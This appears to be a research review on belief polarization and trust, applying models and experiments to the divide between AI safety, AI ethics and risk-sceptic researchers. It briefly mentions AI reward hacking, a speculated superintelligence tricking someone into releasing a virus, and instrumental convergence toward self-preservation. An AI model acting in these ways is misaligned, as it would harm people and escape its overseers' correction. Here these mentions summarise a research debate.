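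With or without the network, adding options made agents less likely to favour the same option but brought their credences in any particular option closer together. Suppose an agent has five pieces of evidence. If there are two options, and three pieces support one and two support the other, her credence in her favourite is 0.67. If there are eight options, and two pieces support one while three others have one piece each, it is only 0.29. She then has a different favourite from many of her colleagues but isn't strongly attached to it.

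Whether more options increase polarization therefore depends on the measure. A survey asking scientists to name the most likely explanation of a disease would find more division as the number of candidates grew, while one asking how probable each explanation was would find milder disagreement. Yes-or-no questions may also make people with moderate opinions on many possibilities look more divided than they are.

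### The symptoms of each mechanism

Distrust, different interpretations of the evidence, and limited communication can each produce lasting disagreement. It may not be clear from people's final credences which one caused it. How they treat the other side's evidence is a better sign of the cause.

| Mechanism | Do people know the other side's evidence? | How do they respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of those who disagree | Yes | They doubt that the reported results are sound |
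| Different Bayes factors | Yes | They accept the results but disagree about what they show |
| Limited exchange | No, or only the best-known part | They accept it and change their minds when they hear it |

Limited exchange is the easiest to detect. An interviewer can ask members of each camp to list the three strongest pieces of evidence for the other side, then show them what they left out. If the omissions matter, the camps' opinions should move closer as soon as members see the missing evidence.

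Distrust and different readings are harder to separate, because both weaken the effect of a report. The sceptic at 0.3 who heard about seven successes from the enthusiast treated them as favouring B by 1.94 to 1 instead of 5.06 to 1. Someone who trusted the report completely could reach the same 1.94 by thinking such results were weaker evidence that B is better. So asking people how much a report changed their minds won't show whether they distrusted it or read the evidence differently.

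One test is to present the same data from different sources. If distrust is the cause, people should respond more strongly when the results come from someone who shares their view or from an anonymous source, but if they read the data differently, the source should make no difference. Another test is to ask people, before an experiment, how probable each possible result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Their answers give each person's Bayes factor without involving anyone's reputation. The answers would show where people disagree but wouldn't explain the disagreement, which may come from different background beliefs, as in Freeborn's barometer example.

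In the dispute over chronic Lyme, physicians can give the same low credence to chronic infection for different reasons. One may distrust the report on the treated macaques because she doubts that the researchers tested them properly. Another may accept that the animals still tested positive but have a different Bayes factor because she thinks this reveals little about patients' symptoms. The evidence from these experiments may never have reached a third. Changing each physician's mind would take a different kind of conversation.

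## Whether people discount those who disagree with them

O'Connor and Weatherall assumed in their model that scientists distrust colleagues who disagree with them, but did not measure this distrust in real people. For the model to explain a real division, people's trust must fall as their beliefs move apart, reach zero at a level of disagreement that occurs in practice, and stay there while the two sides keep exchanging evidence. Most experiments have tested only whether trust falls.

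An experimenter also has to find out whether someone doubts a report because the result seems implausible or because she distrusts the person who delivered it. In the model, Jill judges only the person. Outside the laboratory, the two reasons are hard to tell apart because people who disagree with us usually bring results we didn't expect.

### Judging speakers by what they claim

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether an unexpected claim lowers trust in the person who makes it. In one experiment, 131 people, recruited largely through e-mail lists at Lund University, read a short description of a speaker and rated his reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim he had made and rated him again. For a severe cough, for example, he might recommend drinking plenty of fluids, which people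 expected, or taking Valium, which they didn't.

Expected claims raised the speaker's rating by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Nobody had told the participants that the unexpected claims were false, so they lowered their ratings based on their own opinions. Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Expected claims again raised trust, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20 points, too little to rule out chance.

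A further experiment with 416 people did not mention reliability. Participants imagined overhearing a nurse recommend either valium or fluids for a cough, and later say that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. They found the claim about the new medicine less convincing if he had recommended valium. Across all the scenarios, an unexpected first claim lowered the rating of the next one by 0.64 points out of 10, an effect of 0.38 standard deviations. In some scenarios the two claims were barely related. For example, one speaker predicted that a certain racehorse would win, and then that a certain yacht would. This effect is a small version of the spillover between questions that creates factions in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

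A contradiction between two experts has a similar effect. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked people to judge whether a warehouse fire was arson. A first investigator said it was. Participants' trust rose when a second investigator agreed with him and fell when the second disagreed, although both investigators had about 30 years of experience.

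Telling people who was right may not fully remove the bias. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which participants judged financial assets, saw other people's judgments and then learned the answer. They gave others considerable credit for being right when they had agreed with them, but barely any when they had disagreed.

### Advisers with different politics

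Marks and colleagues tested whether political disagreement would affect trust on a task unrelated to politics. American volunteers had to say whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category. No rule separated blaps from other shapes, so the volunteers were right only about half the time. In a learning stage they answered questions about shapes and about politics, and after each answer saw the response of one of four advisers. The advisers were computer programs, but the volunteers thought they were earlier participants. Two advisers agreed with the volunteer on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%.

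Each volunteer saw every adviser classify 20 shapes and learned whether the answers were correct. An adviser who is right 80% of the time is about 47 times as likely to get exactly 16 of 20 right as one who is right half the time, so the volunteers had enough evidence to identify the good advisers. The volunteers then classified 120 new shapes, each time choosing which of two advisers to consult, and believed that their bonus depended on their performance. The table gives the results for the first experiment, with 97 people, and for a repetition with 101.

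| Adviser | Share of all choices | Rated competence (0–100) | Answers changed when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% right | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Similar politics, 50% right | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Different politics, 80% right | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Different politics, 50% right | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

In both experiments, the volunteers thought the like-minded adviser who guessed was better at the task than the accurate adviser with different politics. In the first experiment they also consulted the like-minded guesser more often, but in the second this difference could have been due to chance. Accuracy mattered more once they had heard an answer. The accurate adviser with different politics led them to change at least as many of their own answers as the like-minded guesser did.

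These results describe only people who had noticed the advisers' politics. More than a third of those who finished the learning stage couldn't reliably say which advisers were more like them, and Marks and colleagues did not let them continue. The last column has a further weakness because the volunteers chose their advisers. As Zhang and Rand (2023) point out in *Sincere or motivated?*, those who consulted a political opponent may have been unusually willing to listen to one.

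Zhang and Rand therefore assigned advisers at random. They asked 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans to rate the accuracy of ten non-political news headlines from 1 to 7. Participants then saw a rating from a Democratic or Republican voter and rated the headline again. The advice always matched the average verdict of three professional fact-checkers, so only the party label differed. Zhang and Rand estimate that Democrats changed their ratings 69% less when the advice came from a Republican. Republicans showed no significant difference.

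The experiment also tested why Democrats discounted the advice. If they privately thought it was good but disliked taking it from a Republican, a large enough reward for accuracy should have changed their behaviour. Raising the maximum bonus from one cent to ten dollars did not narrow the gap. Democrats also said members of their own party were better at the task, although the two parties' average errors were almost identical. Zhang and Rand conclude that the bias came from a sincere but mistaken belief about competence. This supports the model in *Disagreement Spillovers* in which an opponent seems less competent, rather than the one in which the opponent seems to have different goals.

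People could also correct the mistake. After learning that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, participants shifted their estimate of which party was better by about 19 percentage points in its favour. The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model never revise their trust like this. But Zhang and Rand didn't test whether participants then took more of the other party's advice.

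*Processing political misinformation* reports a similar comparison with a famous source. Participants read statements Donald Trump had made as a candidate, with or without his name attached. His name made Democrats believe the statements less and his Republican supporters believe them more. However, many people have a view of Trump's honesty as well as his opinions, so these effects may not come from agreement or disagreement alone.

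Whether a researcher agrees with people can affect their trust more than the researcher's qualifications do. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) gave 1,776 Americans a biography of a fictional researcher who had written a book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or a degree in mechanical engineering and little experience. The researcher's opinion explained 19.5% of the variation in their measure of trust, and expertise explained 7.5%. On a seven-point scale, a qualified researcher who disagreed with the reader scored 4.01, almost the same as an unqualified one whose opinion the reader didn't know (3.98). An unqualified researcher who agreed with the reader scored 5.05.

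Participants with stronger moral convictions about abortion distinguished more sharply between researchers who agreed with them and those who disagreed, but they gave a medical degree as much weight as other participants did. Güngör and colleagues chose abortion because most people already have firm opinions about it, and they warn that expertise may matter more on less contested subjects.

People also consider how a claim fits the speaker's own leanings, which agents in the polarization model never do. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* reports two studies in which political sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own side. In the polarization model, a sceptic whose beliefs were too far from the enthusiast's ignored him even when he reported only three successes in ten. A real sceptic might find that report especially convincing because it went against the enthusiast's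 own view.

### Groups that seem to think alike

Disagreement can also reduce trust in a whole group by making its members look as if they are repeating each other. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, extended Bovens and Hartmann's model to three sources who all say the same thing. In the model, an unreliable source is equally likely to say yes or no. Independent sources each have their own chance of being reliable, while sources that are dependent, perhaps because they read the same newspaper, are either all reliable or all unreliable.

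If each source has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, three independent sources who call a politician guilty multiply the odds of guilt by 27, while three dependent ones multiply them by only 9. If three other people call him innocent, two listeners who both start with a 0.5 probability of guilt can move in opposite directions after hearing the same six people. A listener who thinks the accusers are independent and the defenders dependent ends up at 0.75, while one who thinks the reverse ends up at 0.25.

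The same model explains why people might see their opponents as dependent. Three dependent sources are four times as likely as three independent ones to agree on a false claim. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the sources are dependent or independent. If she gave their claim a probability of 0.1 before hearing it from all three, her credence that they are dependent rises to 0.67. If she gave it 0.9, her credence rises only to 0.57. So a listener who follows Bayes' rule has some reason to give less weight to people who disagree with her.

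Young and colleagues tested the prediction about opposite movements on 351 British participants. In each of four stories, three commentators thought an accused politician was guilty and three thought he was innocent. The story described one group as having very similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, and the other as having very different ones. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. The diverse group moved them 9.3 points towards its position and the similar group moved them 3.9 points towards its own, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. Participants ended 8.0 points closer to innocence when the accusers were the similar group, and 2.9 points closer to guilt when the defenders were.

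The experimenters told participants how alike the commentators were, which nobody does in a real debate. *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025) surveyed 507 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to see whether people form such views on their own. Partisans considered their own party's supporters more independent than the other party's, by 0.87 standard deviations in Britain and 0.82 in the United States. Those who saw the largest difference also had the most polarized beliefs, even after allowing for partisanship and dislike of the other party. The surveys can't show whether the perceived difference or the polarization came first, and the model itself implies that disagreement makes opponents look less independent.

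People also don't always act on what they know about independence. In the arson experiment by Madsen and colleagues, most participants preferred to consult an investigator who had not seen the first report. But they gave his conclusion no more weight than the conclusion of an investigator who had seen the report.

### How scientists judge unwelcome results

Experiments on scientists have mostly varied the result of a study rather than the opinions of its author. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical position. They also agreed little about the quality of the same manuscript.

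Jonathan Koehler found in 1993 that advanced science students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy over parapsychology, judged a study to be better if its result agreed with what they already believed. The bias was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly. Koehler argued that the bias might be defensible on Bayesian grounds, since a surprising result can be a sign of a flawed study.

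This is discounting by result. A reviewer who does it would be suspicious of a surprising result even from a close ally. Mahoney's and Koehler's findings therefore show that scientists aren't neutral judges of evidence, but don't specifically support O'Connor and Weatherall's rule.

In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author, and varied which name the reviewers saw. Of those who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the co-author's. The reviewers therefore judged the same work differently depending on its source, but the study varied the author's fame and didn't test whether reviewers discount people who disagree with them.

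### Whether distrust reverses the effect of evidence

Anti-updating means moving away from what a source reports, which requires more than a low opinion of the source. Collins and colleagues found signs of this when they described speakers as plainly unreliable. Participants rated how convincing a claim was by itself, then rated it again as a statement by, for example, a drug addict. The average rating fell by 0.72 points among 99 people in the first experiment and by 1.73 among 79 in the second. But participants may have assumed at first that the claim came from an ordinary, fairly reliable source. Their ratings would then fall when they learned who had made it, even if they considered that person's statement no evidence for or against the claim.

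John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky reported a clearer case in *Rational Irrationality* (2016). They told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. Most participants moved towards the consensus, and in Australia supporters of free markets moved further than opponents. But Americans who strongly supported unregulated markets became less inclined to accept human-caused warming. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment*, a paper on statistical methods that uses the study as an example, explains the reasoning behind such a reversal. Someone who thinks the information is fraudulent may conclude that nobody would need fraud if the evidence were good.

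Later work suggests that such reversals are rare. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that made people believe the original error more strongly. Their experiments are a better test of resistance to unwelcome facts than of anti-updating, which depends on who delivers the facts.

A 2024 experiment led by Bojana Većkalov comes closer to testing whether people discount those who disagree with them, because it measured participants' trust in climate scientists. It tested the climate consensus message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message corrected misperceptions of the consensus, and it worked better among people with low trust in climate scientists and people on the political right, partly because they had more to correct. It only slightly increased belief in climate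 change itself.

Even the classic demonstration of belief polarization has proved unreliable. *Knowledge through social networks* describes a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people two invented studies of capital punishment, one purporting to show that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Participants moved further apart after reading both. Young and colleagues note that attitudes have rarely polarized when other researchers used this design. They suggest that the effect may depend on whether participants already trust one source more than the other, which none of those experiments measured. This is consistent with Henderson and Gebharter's analysis, in which only a difference in trust can make people diverge.

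### Exchange within and between camps

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, studied groups whose members exchanged estimates, whereas the experiments described so far studied how one person reacts to a few reports. Participants answered factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to err in different directions. They then saw the estimates of others in a network made up entirely of their own party, and could revise their answers. Their answers became more accurate and the gap between the parties shrank, although many theories of polarization predict that such groups will become more extreme.

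Each party in this experiment improved by pooling what its own members knew, so nobody had to trust an opponent. Similarly, the two camps in Hegselmann and Krause's model could reach the truth separately as long as each was drawn somewhat towards it. The sceptics in O'Connor and Weatherall's model cannot improve this way, because none of them is testing B.

In an earlier experiment by Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, liberals and conservatives in mixed networks interpreted a NASA graph of a climate trend and could revise their answers after seeing those of others in the network. Both groups became more accurate, and the difference between them disappeared. When the screen showed party logos or the political identities of the other participants, people learned less and the difference could persist.

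### How far trust falls

None of these experiments found that the average person ignores an opponent completely. In the two experiments by Marks and colleagues, advisers with different politics changed between 6% and 26% fewer answers than equally accurate advisers with similar politics. The commentators in the similar group had 58% less influence than those in the diverse group. Democrats in Zhang and Rand's experiment gave Republican advice 69% less weight than Democratic advice.

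Losses of this size would not permanently divide O'Connor and Weatherall's agents. The sceptic with a credence of 0.05 needed two reports of seven successes in ten to rise above 0.5 when she fully trusted them, and she would need five if she always discounted them by 69%.

An average can hide people who have stopped listening, though, and the model produces a lasting split even if only some people stop. Marks and colleagues' volunteers had about 60 opportunities to consult each adviser. The analysis of influence left out anyone who had not consulted all four advisers at least once, which removed 27 of 97 people in the first experiment and 26 of 101 in the second. But the advisers they avoided were mostly poor ones. The group sizes in the statistical tests imply that at most three people in the first experiment and nine in the second never consulted the accurate adviser with different politics.

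Choosing not to consult someone has the same effect as a discount of 1, because a report can't change the mind of someone who hasn't read it. Among scientists, this may also be more common than reading a report and giving it no weight, since they decide which papers to read and which conferences to attend. An experiment that shows every participant an opponent's report would not detect this avoidance.

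It is also unknown how trust declines as opinions move further apart. Most of these experimenters compared two kinds of source, one that agreed and one that disagreed. This comparison can show that trust differs, but not whether it falls in a straight line, levels off above zero or disappears beyond a certain distance, and permanent polarization depends on which of these happens. They also did not follow the same people through a long exchange. Participants in Zhang and Rand's experiment changed their view of the other party's competence after a single piece of feedback, which suggests that low trust need not last when people can check who was right.

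An experimenter could test the model directly by giving people a bandit problem, pairing those with different credences and letting them exchange real results over many rounds. Asking for each person's credence before and after every report would show how large the discount was at each distance between credences, and whether it ever reached 1.

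## How separate the camps in AI research are

There is little direct evidence of which AI researchers trust each other. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from co-authorship records and surveys of researchers' beliefs. It also concerns two divisions that people often confuse, one between the AI safety and AI ethics communities and the other between the camps concerned and sceptical about an AI catastrophe.

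### Two divisions

The safety community studies how to control AI systems that may one day exceed human abilities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent system could be disastrous for humanity. A 2016 research agenda turned this worry into technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well, and supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

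The ethics community studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as facial recognition that fails more often for some groups, or automated decisions that nobody can appeal. Its members ask whose values a system serves, and look for remedies in regulation and institutions as well as software.

Ethics researchers argue that concern about speculative disasters draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Both complaints are largely about which problems deserve work, and a researcher could accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and still choose to study discrimination.

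The dispute over catastrophe is about how likely it is. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI. He argues in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that building one with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

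Sceptics question both the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe and the proposed ways it could happen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. In the same report, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would probably fail, because every step has to be done in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that centralized control of AI is the bigger danger, since people will get their information through AI.

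The division between the AI safety and AI ethics communities overlaps with the division between researchers who are concerned about AI risk and those who are sceptical of it. But LeCun is a sceptic who does not belong to the ethics community, and most AI researchers belong to neither community. Measuring how separate safety and ethics are is therefore a poor way to estimate how separate the concerned and sceptical camps are.

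### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. They called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored in between. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed.

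Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, across all of that author's papers. More than three-quarters of authors had just one paper in the collection. Roytburg and Miller left them out of the author network because including them made it too sparse to analyse, and the results would have depended on how many one-paper authors each community had. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed, meaning they had some connection with both subjects.

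Collaboration was much more separate than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one community. The share was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. These three percentages are consistent if every author, including the mixed ones, counts towards one side. Of every 100 links, about 47 would then be between two safety authors, 36 between two ethics authors and 17 between the communities. If the same authors had paired up at random, about 49 would have crossed.

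Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a joint paper counts toward each co-author's score and makes them look more alike. A pure safety author can't have a pure ethics co-author, since their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller found that the real network was significantly more segregated than versions with randomly shuffled labels. But shuffling also removes the resemblance that co-authors get from sharing a paper, so the comparison can't show how much of the segregation the scoring produced.

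The contact that does exist between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88%. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figures were still 53% and 86%. So most of this concentration reflects the network as a whole, in which a few prolific authors link almost everyone, rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

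The camps also look less separate by another measure. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship data can't establish that. A specialist in reinforcement learning and a lawyer who studies algorithmic hiring might trust each other completely but have no reason to write a paper together. They may also have different methods, departments and funders. Comparing safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, would show whether 83% is unusual.

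### How the communities write about each other

What researchers write about the other community is a better guide to their attitude to it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

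They distinguished four ways of dealing with the tension between the fields:

- radical confrontation, in which one side tries to discredit the other
- disengagement, in which a paper doesn't deal with the other field's positions
- compartmentalized coexistence, in which the concerns of both fields appear side by side without any real discussion of the tension
- critical bridging, in which a paper faces the disagreements and also looks for problems the fields can work on together

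A language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it integrated the two. By these ratings, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. The other 163 papers were examples of coexistence (72), bridging (59) or confrontation (32).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves. At first, their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings where they found those reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The second ratings weren't independent of the model's, so the higher figures are weaker evidence that the model's ratings were accurate.

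The word "disengagement" also suggests more hostility than the ratings can show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on biased credit scoring counts as disengaged simply because it doesn't discuss reward hacking. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

Open confrontation was rare, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. Some of the ethics papers argued that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Others argued that attention to future threats hides present harm. These are objections to the safety side's claims and priorities, and they don't show that the critics would doubt a safety researcher's data.

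Both fields study opaque systems, misleading benchmarks, weak governance, poorly documented data, malicious use and systems that fail when conditions change. Both also work on some of the same remedies, including methods for learning what people value, auditing systems and explaining their decisions. But they approach these subjects differently. When the data change, for example, safety researchers usually worry about performance and ethics researchers about fairness.

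Papers that engaged directly with the other field dealt with questions of value more often. About 31% of the bridging papers discussed moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the bridging or confrontational papers dealt with how well systems resist attack, while about 20% of disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to classify how the 163 more engaged papers treated particular risks and remedies. It labelled 71% of these treatments as endorsements, 26% as qualified acceptance and 1.4% as rejection. Nobody checked these labels independently, but the results suggest that the two communities aren't denying each other's findings.

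### Whether risk estimates form two clusters

If researchers had split into two camps over catastrophe, many would give it a probability near zero, many a high one, and few anything in between. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

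AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, found few confident optimists or pessimists. Of the 68% who thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, nearly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts ran a later round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures that appear to come from it. A quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and three-quarters at 25% or less, with the rest ranging up to 100%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Half of the answers fell between 1% and 25%, so they look more like a continuous spread with a long tail than two clusters, though these figures can't rule out a gap somewhere on the scale.

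In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a researcher who puts the probability at 1% and another who puts it at 25% have a belief distance of 0.24. They would ignore each other only if the mistrust multiplier were above about 4.2, and the main simulations used values from 0 to 3. LeCun, who puts the probability at effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, would ignore each other at almost any multiplier above 1. The best-known figures in the dispute are therefore much further apart than typical researchers. But subtracting probabilities may understate how far apart people feel, since the odds at 25% are 33 times the odds at 1%.

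Newer surveys also found many intermediate answers. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the risk from AI that improves itself. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good, which implies that at least a dozen of them also found the risk at least somewhat plausible.

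The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group thought too little was known to give an estimate. The model cannot represent this group, because each of its agents has a credence, and declining to estimate a probability is different from estimating it at 50%.

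The results also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of professionals had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect, compared with 56% in an earlier Pew Research Center survey.

Wording can matter just as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out this weakness of expert surveys. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and co-authors report that respondents gave an even chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Answers about extinction were steadier. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three versions of the question produced a median of 5%, and a fourth produced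 10%.

None of these surveys shows whether the disagreement is stable. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date in the previous year's survey, so the field can change its forecasts quickly. But totals from separate surveys don't show whether the same people stayed concerned or sceptical. Finding out would require surveying the same researchers repeatedly.

### Whether beliefs about AI come in bundles

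Weatherall and O'Connor's model of factions predicts that a researcher's opinion on one question will help predict their opinions on others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such patterns among 111 experts, most of them academics. About 10% of those he contacted replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements, with the standard deviation across all respondents.

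| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.31 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 1.07 |
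| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 1.13 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 1.17 |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

Field concluded that experts fall into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. He inferred this from correlations between the statements and did not sort the respondents into clusters. A single range of opinion from relaxed to worried would produce the same correlations.

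The spread of the ratings doesn't show whether researchers form separate camps either. Two equal camps at 1 and 5 would give a standard deviation of 2, while answers spread evenly over the scale would give 1.41. The actual figures are lower than both, so most people weren't at the extremes. But two milder camps at 2 and 4 would also give a lower figure, a standard deviation of 1.

Many respondents did not fit either description neatly. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

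Later writers have made the division sound sharper. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as identifying two polarized camps, one with a low and one with a high "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. But his results cover agreement with statements, not estimates of that probability.

Views on timing, control and policy were correlated. Respondents who wanted to build AGI soon rated the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted to build it rated it 1.8. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about was also strongly correlated with other beliefs. But anyone who thinks an AI will be easy to switch off has a reason to be less afraid of building it. Such connections can develop without distrust, whereas the model of factions is meant to explain links between beliefs that have no bearing on each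 other.

The statement about AI welfare is a better test because it has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Field found that agreement with it had almost no correlation with the other beliefs, which is evidence against a tightly bound faction. He also describes support for it as similar across professional groups, although the safety researchers' average was a full point higher. That difference may not mean much, because all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's research.

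Opinions about policy don't divide into clear camps either. Grace and colleagues found disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the respondents in what seems to be the Cybernews survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

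*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a study by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 researchers called the automation of AI research a serious or primary risk. Yet researchers in the study doubted that anyone could define effective limits on it.

Some of the disagreement may come from limited exchange between the camps. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. The influence may also run the other way, since people who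 already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

The camps also differ in their standards of evidence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a safety event in October 2026, describes academics as wary of speculation because earlier AI researchers had damaged the field's reputation by overpromising. A researcher with this attitude might give little weight to an argument about future AI, no matter who made it.

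### Measuring trust directly

Field randomly assigned each respondent in his survey a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages clearly changed their beliefs. The passages differed in argument as well as author, so readers may have preferred Russell's because of what he wrote or because of who he was.

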